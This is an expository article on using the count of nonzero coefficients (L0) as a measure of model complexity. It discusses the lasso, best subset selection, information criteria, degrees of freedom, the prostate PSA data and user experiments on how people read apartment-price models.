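# Counting nonzero coefficients as a measure of how complex a model or explanation is

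## What is counted and why the count is so common

A linear model predicts a quantity by multiplying each input by a number and adding up the results. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often measure such a model's complexity by counting how many of those numbers are not zero. They apply the same count to simple explanations of complicated models and to the internal workings of neural networks. The count is called sparsity, model size or "L0 norm", among other names. People who prefer a low count usually hope it will make the model less likely to fit noise in the data and simple enough for a person to understand.

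Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on ten features, a feature being a measured input to a model. The ten are annual income in thousands of pounds, missed payments in the past two years, existing debt as a percentage of income, age, savings, years in the current job, years at the current address, number of credit cards, number of recent applications and size of the loan. The bank's model (an invented one) is

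score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 6 × missed payments − 0.2 × debt percentage.

The numbers 0.5, −6 and −0.2 are coefficients. The other seven features have a coefficient of zero, so they drop out of the formula. An applicant who earns £40,000, has missed two payments and owes 30% of her income scores 40 + 20 − 12 − 6 = 42. The function is linear because an extra thousand pounds of income always adds half a point, whatever the other features are.

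Write the ten coefficients as a vector w. Its L0 count is the number of nonzero entries:

||w||_0 = Σ_j 1[w_j ≠ 0],

where the bracket equals 1 if the coefficient differs from zero and 0 otherwise. Here the count is 3. (The constant 40 usually stays out of it.) A vector with few nonzero entries for its length is sparse, and the opposite is dense. The word "norm" is a habit. A true norm doubles when every coefficient doubles, and this count stays at three. That indifference to size is useful when the bank starts recording income in pounds instead of thousands: the coefficient falls to 0.0005 and the count does not move. It also means that a coefficient too small to change any lending decision adds as much to the count as one that settles most of them.

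If an analyst fits all ten coefficients to past loans by ordinary regression, practically all ten come out nonzero, because even an irrelevant feature correlates slightly with the outcomes by chance. To get zeros, the analyst needs regularisation, a penalty or limit added to the fitting so that the model follows noise less closely. In one version, the analyst chooses w to minimise the prediction error plus λ||w||_0, where λ is the penalty for each nonzero coefficient.

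Income and savings tend to rise together, so they are correlated and each carries information about the other. The bank might replace income with savings in its model and predict almost as well. The count would still be three, but the bank would give rejected applicants a different reason.

### Four objects of counting

In the bank's model, the count applies to the formula that makes the decision. If the bank replaces that formula with a neural network, an analyst can use a method such as LIME to fit a small linear function that imitates the network for applicants similar to one particular applicant. If this function, called a surrogate explanation, has three nonzero coefficients, that count describes only the surrogate, and the network may well use all ten features. The count also does not measure how faithful the surrogate is, meaning how accurately it reflects what the network computes.

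A similar count applies to feature attributions, which score each feature's contribution to one prediction. The software library *xai_evals* (2025) defines an explanation's complexity as the fraction of features with a nonzero score.

Researchers also count a network's active units, meaning those that output a nonzero number for a given input. Each unit outputs zero for many inputs. A sparse autoencoder makes use of these zeros. It is a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, with its units' outputs as the coefficients. The count of active units can differ between inputs even when the network stays the same, so one sentence might activate forty units and the next sixty.

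The weights of a network, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing between units, stay fixed after training, so a count of nonzero weights describes the network for every input. The count of active units depends on the input, and either count can be low while the other is high. People may call a model sparse because of either one, so the term is ambiguous unless they say which count they mean.

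### How common the count is

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) make the fullest attempt to sort out the formulas. They began with five years of papers from two large machine-learning conferences, followed the citations and searched for the key terms they found. They sorted nearly all the formulas into four properties: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good across groups of people). They define complexity as the cognitive effort a user must exert to understand the explanation, and say they deliberately chose effort over size. But they concede that the formulas in the literature all measure some kind of size, which is a property of the explanation rather than of the user's effort.

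For explanations that are continuous functions, a class that includes linear models, Subhash and colleagues call the number of nonzero coefficients "one very common approach". They also list a measure of how far a function departs from a linear one. Their measures for feature attributions include entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is feature i's share of the total attribution. If three features contribute a third each, the entropy is about 1.10. If one contributes 98% and the other two 1% each, it is about 0.11. The L0 count is three in both cases, so entropy seems closer here to how complex a reader would find the explanation, though Subhash and colleagues warn that it may not match how people think of complexity either.

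Specialists write as if the count of nonzero coefficients were the most common measure of complexity for linear models. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) call the number of terms the standard way of measuring model complexity in statistics. In *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) call it the typical proxy for interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of models meant to be readable, still compares linear models by their nonzero coefficients.

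The only tallies that exist are for explanation size, a broader category that includes rules and the length of paths through a decision tree as well as features. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022) lists 39 papers that measure an explanation's compactness by its size, eight that measure how small a change to the input would alter the outcome, and three that measure redundancy. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups. Explanation size came third with 51 references, behind comparison with a known right answer (119) and tests that remove the features an explanation ranks highest (75). However, this review looked for original proposals of a metric, so its counts are a poor guide to how often people use each one.

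Inconsistent terminology makes a more detailed tally difficult. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys of explainable AI (XAI), describes papers that use the same metric name for different formulas. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) defines "sparseness" as a Gini index, which measures how unequally the attribution is spread and does not count zeros. The choice of formula also affects the rankings. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that process documents, reports correlations of only about 0.54 to 0.66 between the rankings from three complexity metrics, including a sparsity metric and an entropy metric.

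Counting nonzero coefficients can therefore fairly be called the most common measure of complexity for linear models, though this claim rests on specialists' statements and not on a tally. For explanations in general, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that people who measure simplicity usually measure size.

### Reasons for its popularity

The count is easy to check because it is a whole number, and two people looking at the same list of coefficients will agree on it if they agree on when a tiny number is zero. This also makes methods easy to compare. *Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (2020) compares methods for predicting patients' survival from molecular measurements. The average number of nonzero coefficients ranged from 7 for one variant of the lasso to 984 for a ridge method that is not designed to drop features.

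The count also applies to any function that has coefficients, whether it predicts a price, a probability or a survival time. Random forests have no such coefficients, so the survival benchmark had to leave them out of the comparison. For trees and rules, researchers instead count leaves, rules or the conditions within rules. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, group coefficients, leaves and rules together as "model size", but five leaves may not be as simple as five coefficients. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares models only within the same family, and notes that even there a count of terms ignores that squared terms and products of features are harder to follow than plain ones.

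Computers can minimise the count, or something close to it. A laptop can try all 120 ways to choose three features from ten, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten from a thousand, which is too many to try. The lasso avoids this search by penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (the L1 penalty). This makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Ustun and colleagues point out that the lasso is guaranteed to find the right sparse solution only under conditions that real data rarely meet, and that it also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. They minimise the count directly with integer programming, and report that this is realistic for thousands of examples and hundreds of features.

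These three reasons are about convenience, and they would hold even if the count had nothing to do with understanding. The other two are empirical claims and could be false.

One reason for counting nonzero coefficients is that a shorter model is easier to understand. Ustun and colleagues cite the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Bertsimas and colleagues offer a more formal argument, in which a linear model is explained by starting with all coefficients at zero and changing one at a time. The smallest number of steps that reaches the finished model is its number of nonzero coefficients, or L0 count, so the count measures the length of the shortest explanation of this kind.

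Their own toy example shows a weakness in counting steps. It predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9, and the best model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight in standardised units. Before any step, the mean squared error is 2.04. Adding height first lowers the error to 1.13, and adding weight then lowers it to 0.25. If weight is added first, the error rises to 4.74, because heavier children are generally older but the coefficient for weight is negative. Adding height then brings it down to the same 0.25. Both explanations take two steps, even though the second passes through a model that is worse than having none.

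Few experiments have tested whether people understand smaller models better, or even whether they prefer them, which is a weaker test. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Michael Pazzani's complaint in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. They also found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that 0.7% of papers in the field include evidence from a human evaluation. The estimate relies on a keyword search, which would miss studies that describe their participants in other words. Even if the true share were several times higher, most claims that a sparse model is easier to read would still be assumptions.

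The other empirical claim is that only a few causes matter in the world, so a model with few nonzero coefficients resembles the process behind the data. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) say that analysts can impose sparsity if they believe few signals are at work, but should check that the same features survive small changes in the data before interpreting them. Sometimes the belief is wrong. In satellite images, a forest or a field covers much of the picture, so a correct explanation of why a model recognised it spreads over a great many pixels. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* shows that complexity metrics give such an explanation a worse score because it is spread out, even though it is accurate.

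### Complexity for fitting and complexity for reading

A model overfits when it follows accidents of the data it was fitted to and so predicts new cases badly. Statisticians have their own complexity measures for this danger. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria score a model as

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters, L is the likelihood of the data under the model and n is the number of observations. Lower is better. With 500 past loans, each extra coefficient costs the bank's model 2 points under AIC and about 6.2 under BIC. Ustun and colleagues write that "complexity measures are not interpretability measures" and name these two criteria as useful for judging generalisation and poor for judging whether anyone can understand the model. They allow that the two kinds of measure sometimes overlap, as with the number of nodes in a tree.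 For a linear model the overlap is easy to see, because k is the L0 count plus a constant or two.

One kind of complexity can still change without the other. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, would shrink all ten of the bank's coefficients but make few or none of them zero. The model would follow noise less closely, but a loan officer would have just as much to read. If the bank instead collects 10,000 features and a computer picks the three that fit best, the loan officer reads three coefficients, as before. But there are about 167 billion ways to choose three features from 10,000, so some will match the past loans by luck. The formulas assume that the analyst chose the features before looking at the data, so a k of three badly understates how freely this model could follow noise.

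## Choosing predictors of prostate cancer markers

A small data set from a 1989 study by Stamey and colleagues has become a standard example for teaching how to choose which measurements belong in a model. It covers 97 men who were about to have their prostates removed. The aim is to use eight features to predict the logarithm of each man's level of prostate specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer. Four of the features are the logarithms of cancer volume, prostate weight, the amount of benign enlargement, and capsular penetration (how far the cancer has grown into the prostate's outer layer). The other four are age, whether the cancer has reached the seminal vesicles, the Gleason score (a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the cells look), and the percentage of Gleason scores that are 4 or 5.

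Robert Tibshirani used these data as his first example of the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). He standardised the features, so each coefficient gives the change in log PSA when a feature rises by one standard deviation. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors with no penalty, gave all eight features nonzero coefficients. Their sizes ranged from 0.69 for cancer volume, enough to double the predicted PSA, to 0.03 for the Gleason score. The lasso kept only cancer volume, prostate weight and seminal vesicle invasion. Best subset selection, which finds the best-fitting model with at most k nonzero coefficients, kept the same three.

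Tibshirani also refitted the lasso to 200 simulated versions of the data. The middle 90% of the estimates included zero for every feature except cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion. Prostate weight may therefore not belong in the model, which makes the count of three nonzero coefficients less certain.

Later analysts split the data to see how well such models predict PSA for men who played no part in the fitting. The documentation of the R data set *prostate* marks 67 men for fitting and 30 for testing. On that split, the four methods give these coefficients:

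| Feature | Least squares | Best subset | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer volume (log) | 0.680 | 0.740 | 0.420 | 0.533 |
| Prostate weight (log) | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.169 |
| Age | −0.141 | 0 | −0.046 | 0 |
| Benign enlargement (log) | 0.210 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.002 |
| Seminal vesicle invasion | 0.305 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.094 |
| Capsular penetration (log) | −0.288 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Gleason score | −0.021 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
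| Percentage of scores 4 or 5 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.133 | 0 |
| **Nonzero coefficients** | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| **Mean squared error on the 30 men** | 0.521 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.479 |

The analysts chose the strength of each penalty by tenfold cross-validation. They fitted the model to nine tenths of the 67 men, measured its error on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until each tenth had been used once for testing. They then took the simplest model whose estimated error was within one standard error of the lowest.

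Least squares did worst, as we would expect if some of its eight coefficients were fitting noise. But the best subset model with two coefficients and the ridge model with eight had the same error. A fifth method, which regresses PSA on seven weighted combinations of the features, had the lowest error, 0.449, and also gives every feature a nonzero coefficient. These differences are not good evidence for one method over another, because the standard errors of the test errors range from about 0.11 to 0.18. A rerun of the lasso in R gave 0.489 instead of 0.479, so switching software altered the error almost as much as switching methods did.

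The lasso's coefficient of 0.002 for benign enlargement and ridge's 0.000 for capsular penetration both count as nonzero but barely affect a prediction. The ridge coefficient appears as 0.000 only because the table rounds it.

### Why the lasso produces zeros

In Tibshirani's example, the lasso and best subset selection chose the same three features but gave them different coefficients. Best subset selection gave 0.65 for cancer volume, 0.25 for prostate weight and 0.28 for seminal vesicle invasion, while the lasso gave 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16.

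The reason is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and each has a sum of squares of one. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each feature. If b is a feature's least squares coefficient, moving it to some other value β adds ½(b − β)² to half the squared error. The lasso minimises

½(b − β)² + λ|β|

for each feature separately. Suppose b is positive. For β above zero, the slope of this expression is β − b + λ, which reaches zero at β = b − λ. That solution exists only if b is larger than λ. If b is smaller, the expression rises as soon as β leaves zero, so the minimum is at exactly zero. The argument for negative b is the same with the signs reversed, and the general solution is

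β = sign(b) × max(|b| − λ, 0).

This rule is soft thresholding. It sets small coefficients to zero and moves every other coefficient towards zero by λ.

Ridge regression replaces λ|β| with ½λβ², and the solution becomes b/(1 + λ), which is zero only if b is zero. The slope of the ridge penalty is λβ, which approaches zero as β does, so even a tiny b makes the coefficient nonzero. The slope of the lasso penalty stays at λ however small β becomes.

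Best subset selection can be written as a penalty of λ for each nonzero coefficient β. The penalty does not depend on the size of β, so shrinking has no benefit, and a feature that stays in the model keeps its full coefficient b. Including the feature reduces half the squared error by ½b², which exceeds λ only if |b| is above √(2λ). Keeping only the features that pass this threshold is called hard thresholding.

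Here is what the three rules do to four least squares coefficients, with both thresholds at 0.5 and a ridge penalty of λ = 0.5:

| Least squares | Soft thresholding (lasso) | Hard thresholding (best subset) | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Soft and hard thresholding both leave three nonzero coefficients, but their predictions differ considerably. Hard thresholding can also change a coefficient abruptly. If new data moved the last coefficient from 0.49 to 0.51 before thresholding, hard thresholding would change the result from 0 to 0.51, while soft thresholding would change it from 0 to 0.01. Tibshirani criticized subset selection because small changes in the data could produce a very different model.

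The prostate features are correlated, so these formulas do not hold exactly for them. When two features are strongly correlated, the lasso's choice between them can also depend on small random variations in the data. Still, the lasso's coefficients were smaller than those from best subset selection by similar amounts: 0.09 for cancer volume, 0.15 for prostate weight and 0.12 for seminal vesicle invasion. This removed 14% of the coefficient for cancer volume but 60% of the one for prostate weight, so anyone who read the lasso's coefficients as effect sizes would badly underestimate the effect of prostate weight.

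### A charge for each coefficient

An analyst needs more than misfit to decide how many features to keep. Adding a feature to a least squares model never increases the sum of squared errors on the data used for fitting, even if the feature is random noise, so an analyst who went by misfit alone would always keep all eight.

It was mainly through the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, with their charge for each coefficient, that the count became a guard against overfitting in statistics. In a regression with normally distributed noise they become, up to a constant,

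AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k and BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where RSS is the sum of squared errors, and n and k are again the numbers of observations and nonzero coefficients.

Tibshirani's published figures imply that RSS was about 8.24% larger with three features than with all eight. With 97 men, this adds 97 × ln(1.0824), or about 7.7, to the misfit term in both AIC and BIC. Dropping five coefficients reduces the AIC penalty by 10, so the three-feature model is better by 2.3, a fairly small margin. The BIC penalty is ln 97, or about 4.57, per coefficient, so dropping five reduces it by 22.9 and the smaller model is better by 15.2.

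The corrected AIC, designed for small samples, penalizes large models more heavily than the standard AIC. The course notes *Chapter 8 “Best Subsets” Variable Selection in our Prostate Cancer Study* recommend it when there are 40 or fewer observations per candidate feature, and these data have about 12.

### Searching through the subsets

Each feature is either in or out of a model, so p features give 2^p subsets. The eight prostate features give only 256, but thirty features give about a billion and forty give about a trillion.

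Branch and bound can find the best subset of features without fitting every subset. Suppose the algorithm is looking for the best three-feature model of PSA and has already found the one that Tibshirani reports, whose RSS is 8.24% above that of the full model. It then fits all the features except cancer volume. Tibshirani's figures imply that this seven-feature model has an RSS about 51% above the full model's. No subset of those seven features can fit better than all seven, so the algorithm can rule out all 128 subsets without cancer volume after a single regression. The method works well when some features clearly matter, and much less well when many subsets fit about equally well.

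Best subset selection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. According to Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, statisticians accepted for many years that it was infeasible beyond 30-odd features, a view shaped by the software available.

*Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) raised the limit by rewriting the task as a mixed integer optimisation problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The paper estimates that better algorithms and faster hardware together made general-purpose solvers for such problems 200 billion times faster between 1990 and 2014, enough to reduce more than 6,000 years of computing to one second. Its method first finds a good subset quickly and gives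 it to the solver as a starting point. The solver then keeps improving both the best model found and the bound on how good any model could be. When the best model reaches the bound, it is proved optimal. If the analyst stops the solver early, the remaining gap is the most by which the best model found could fall short of the optimum.

Hastie and his co-authors judge that problems with hundreds or thousands of features can now be solved. The lasso is still far quicker, taking less than a hundredth of a second on a standard laptop to compute solutions for 100 penalty strengths with 500 observations and 100 features.

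The best subset, even when it can be found, may not predict best. In their 2015 simulations, Bertsimas and his co-authors found that best subset selection predicted better than the lasso. Hastie and his co-authors repeated and extended the comparison, and objected that the original data had unusually little noise. They measured this by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the part of the outcome that the features can explain divided by the variance of the rest. A model can explain at most SNR/(1 + SNR) of the outcome's variance. The 2015 simulations used ratios from about 2 to 10, so a perfect model would have explained between 67% and 91% of the variance. In the experience of Hastie and his co-authors, explaining 50% is rare with noisy observational data, and 20% may be more typical.

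Over a wider range of ratios, best subset selection generally predicted better when there was little noise, and the lasso when there was a lot. In one setup with 70 observations, 30 mildly correlated features and a ratio of 0.7, the lasso was more accurate. Best subset selection was more accurate when the ratio was 2 and the features were uncorrelated. The thresholding rules explain this fairly well. When the data are noisy, a search tends to select features whose coefficients were overestimated by chance, so shrinking them helps. When there is little noise, the large coefficients are already about right, and shrinking them makes them less accurate.

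The relaxed lasso, a compromise, performed best overall. The analyst uses the lasso to choose the features, refits their coefficients by least squares, and takes a weighted average of the two sets of coefficients. In Tibshirani's prostate example, the lasso gave cancer volume a coefficient of 0.56 and least squares on the same three features gave 0.65, so an equal weighting would give about 0.61. The number of nonzero coefficients is three under any weighting.

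I don't expect this to settle which method to use for PSA. The prostate models have about half the error of predicting the average, so the signal-to-noise ratio in these data is near 1, between the conditions that favour each method.

### Degrees of freedom

The charge in AIC relies on k being the right measure of how strongly a method follows noise. Statisticians define that quantity directly, as the degrees of freedom of a fitting method:

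df = (1/σ²) Σ_i Cov(ŷ_i, y_i),

where y_i is the observed outcome for person i, ŷ_i is the model's fitted value for that person and σ² is the variance of the noise. Imagine repeating the prostate study with the same 97 men but fresh noise in their PSA readings. If a man's fitted value moves up and down with his own reading, the covariance is large and the method is following noise. If the method ignored the readings and predicted the same number every time, every covariance would be zero.

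For least squares with a fixed set of k features, the degrees of freedom are exactly k. This is where the count earns its place in statistics. Degrees of freedom also determine how far the fit to the original data flatters the model. If someone took new readings from the same men, the expected sum of squared errors would be higher than on the original readings by

2σ² × df.

Dividing by σ² and replacing df with k gives the 2k penalty in AIC. This penalty is therefore the right size for features chosen in advance and fitted without shrinkage.

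Ridge regression can use fewer degrees of freedom than it has nonzero coefficients. With uncorrelated features scaled as before, it multiplies every least-squares coefficient by 1/(1 + λ), so eight features use 8/(1 + λ) degrees of freedom, which is 5 when λ = 0.6. In the data on the 67 men, the features are correlated and the formula is a little longer. Cross-validation chose a ridge model that also has 5 degrees of freedom, and all eight of its coefficients are nonzero.

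Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani proved in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) that the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of the lasso's degrees of freedom. If the lasso keeps four coefficients on average at a given penalty, it uses four degrees of freedom. This is surprising because the lasso uses the outcomes to decide which features to keep, which adds degrees of freedom. On average, shrinking the coefficients removes exactly as many degrees of freedom as choosing the features adds.

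Soft thresholding helps explain this. A coefficient below the threshold is set to zero, so it does not respond to small changes in the data. Above the threshold, it moves one for one with the least squares coefficient, as it would in a model with fixed features, and it does not jump as it crosses the threshold. Each feature therefore contributes one degree of freedom when it is in the model and none when it is out, so the total, on average, is the expected number of nonzero coefficients.

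The result assumes a penalty fixed in advance, but in practice analysts nearly always tune the penalty on the same data. It also fails for close relatives of the lasso such as the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. The ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients further, so the number of nonzero coefficients is not an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom.

### What a search costs

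Best subset selection uses the outcomes to choose features and then fits them at full strength, so no shrinkage offsets the degrees of freedom that the search adds. Suppose PSA were unrelated to all eight features, the features were uncorrelated, and the noise had a variance of 1. Each least squares coefficient would then be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Including a feature would lower the sum of squared errors by the square of its coefficient, which is 1 on average, so a feature chosen in advance would use one degree of freedom.

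If the analyst instead keeps the single best feature out of eight, the reduction is the largest of eight squared standard normals. Its average is

E[max(z₁², …, z₈²)] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − [2Φ(√x) − 1]⁸) dx ≈ 3.46,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The model has one nonzero coefficient and uses about three and a half degrees of freedom. Keeping the best two uses about 5.3. Keeping all eight uses exactly 8, because there is then nothing to search for.

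With 67 men, and leaving out the constant term, a model with no features would have an expected sum of squared errors of 67. The best single feature would appear to lower this to about 63.5. On new readings, the feature would raise the sum to about 70.5, because it is useless and its coefficient adds error. The gap between the apparent and new sums is 6.9, but AIC adds a penalty of 2 for the one coefficient.

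A penalty this low easily lets useless features into the model. If the noise variance is known, AIC admits any of these uncorrelated features whose squared coefficient exceeds 2. A single useless feature passes about 16% of the time, and at least one of eight passes about 75% of the time. With 97 men, BIC raises the threshold to 4.57 but still admits at least one of the eight in about 23% of studies.

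In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, Ryan Tibshirani (2014) named the extra degrees of freedom that come from searching for features "search degrees of freedom". For methods that fit the selected features by least squares, they equal the total degrees of freedom minus the expected number of nonzero coefficients. One of his simulations had 20 observations and 10 features, in two groups of highly correlated features. When best subset selection kept slightly fewer than three features on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom. The lasso's degrees of freedom stayed close to its average number of nonzero coefficients throughout.

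He derived an exact formula for uncorrelated features, using the version of best subset selection that adds a penalty of λ for each nonzero coefficient. With 100 features and no signal, the search adds the most extra degrees of freedom, nearly 50, when the model keeps about 32 features on average. He admits that he has no fully satisfying intuitive explanation for why the peak comes there rather than at 50 features, where there are the most subsets to choose from.

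The number of degrees of freedom that searching adds depends heavily on how clearly one set of features fits best. When he gave ten of the 100 features very strong effects and the other 90 none, a search that kept ten features on average added almost none. Best subset selection found the same ten every time, so it behaved like a model with features fixed in advance. A search that kept only five added more than 30, because many sets of five strong features fitted about equally well and the choice among them depended on noise. The same k can therefore measure overfitting accurately in one data set and be far too low in another, and the analyst usually does not know which case applies.

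The proof that best subset selection always uses more degrees of freedom than its count of nonzero coefficients covers only uncorrelated features. A follow-up, *Degrees of Freedom* (2023), still cites the result for that case. For correlated features, the evidence comes from simulations, which show the same pattern. In the setup with 70 observations and 30 features, Hastie and colleagues also found that best subset selection used more degrees of freedom than its count, as did forward stepwise selection, which adds one feature at a time and takes less computation.

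For a published model with three coefficients, three is a fair measure of its capacity to overfit only if the analyst fixed the features beforehand or used something like the lasso. If the analyst searched for the best features, the reader also needs to know how many were tried, which papers do not always report. Counting every available coefficient is also unreliable, since large neural networks can have far more weights than training examples and still predict new cases well.

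## Testing whether people understand models with fewer features

A count of nonzero coefficients can be a fair measure of overfitting without showing how well people understand a model. To learn whether people understand models with fewer features better, researchers have to give them models with different numbers of features and watch what they do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, with 3,800 people and a model of New York apartment prices.

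The apartments had sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. Each had eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The shorter of two linear models used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The longer model kept these three numbers and added coefficients for the other six features. The models explained 82% of the variance in prices. The researchers chose nearly all the test apartments so that the two models' predictions agreed after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in how people behaved therefore came from how the model looked rather than how well it predicted prices.

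For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly divided them into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight features of every apartment.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each after guessing it. They then worked through twelve new ones. The groups with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. Ten of the twelve were ordinary apartments, and the 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for them:

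| Model | People | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients shown | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients shown | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
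| Eight features, coefficients hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

### Guessing what the model will predict

The group that saw two coefficients was clearly the best at simulation, which means working out what a model will predict from what one has seen of it. Going from two features to eight nearly doubled the error when the coefficients were shown, but raised it by only about a sixth when they were hidden. Showing the coefficients helped when there were two, but people who saw all eight did slightly worse than people who saw none.

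Even the best group was off by $132,000, about 11% of the average selling price. The formula was on the screen and takes little arithmetic. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000, or $1,015,000. Many participants must have estimated instead of calculating, so the experiment measures how people use a short formula in practice, not how well they could use it if they worked it out on paper.

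A small pilot for a later experiment suggests that some people memorized the short model. Participants guessed each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction, and those who had seen the two coefficients on earlier apartments guessed closer to that prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the coefficients, which were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

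The simulation result is the best evidence in these experiments for counting coefficients, but the two models differed in more than the number of features. The six extra features included distances in thousandths of a mile. The coefficient for total rooms was negative because that feature overlaps with the number of bedrooms, and a reader could easily have taken it for a mistake. A model with eight convenient features might have been easier to simulate. The experiments also included no models with three to seven features, so they don't show whether the difficulty grows steadily or jumps at some point.

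### Following the model's advice

Every group of participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model. Its average error on the ten ordinary apartments was about $180,000, based on the published predictions. The researchers expected people to stay closer to a two-feature model whose workings they could see than to an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden.

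They found no such effect. The average gap was $155,000 for the first group and $151,000 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The number of features had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the model, and people who saw the coefficients followed it slightly less closely. Participants reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the short, visible model than in the long, hidden one, but they did not act on that extra confidence.

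New York prices are unusually high, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. The main results held, but the difference in confidence disappeared.

A third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure of influence. Participants estimated every price before they met the model and revised their estimates afterwards. The weight of advice is

|second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

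Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Unlike the earlier measure, weight of advice can distinguish people who moved toward the model's prediction from people who already agreed with it. Again, it did not differ significantly between the short, visible model and the long, hidden one.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

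The last two apartments in the first experiment were chosen to make the models predict badly. Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bathrooms an apartment of that size should have. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which both models priced at about $1.5 million.

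For the invented apartment, participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who did not, even though reading "$350,000 per bathroom" on the screen should have helped them see the problem. They also made worse estimates for the real apartment, where people with no model did best. The second experiment gave the same results.

The number of features had little to do with this. Its effect for the invented apartment was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.29) and only just significant in the second (p = 0.045). The harm came from displaying the coefficients, and keeping the number of features low did not prevent it. The study is therefore not good evidence against simple models, although people often cite it as such.

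In the third experiment the harm disappeared. Participants had looked at every apartment before they saw the model, so the researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted the earlier groups from the odd combination of rooms. People who simulated the model well may also have stayed close to the high figure they had just worked out.

The fourth experiment tested this explanation with 800 people and only the two-feature model. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, and half of them saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million among people who saw the coefficients and $1.32 million among those who did not. With the message, it was $1.27 million in both groups. So even two coefficients were enough to distract people who had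 not seen the message.

All the participants were laypeople in a short online session. An estate agent who used the model every day might learn to catch its mistakes. Participants with the two-feature model also knew six other features of each apartment that the model ignored. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that this may have made the model seem too crude to follow, and that participants might have judged it differently if they had known that the other six features would barely improve its accuracy.

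### The magical numbers

The usual argument for short models comes from the psychology of memory and is much older than these experiments. It starts with Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which discussed two limits that both seemed to lie near seven: the number of categories people can tell apart when judging a single stimulus, and the number of items they can repeat back immediately after hearing them.

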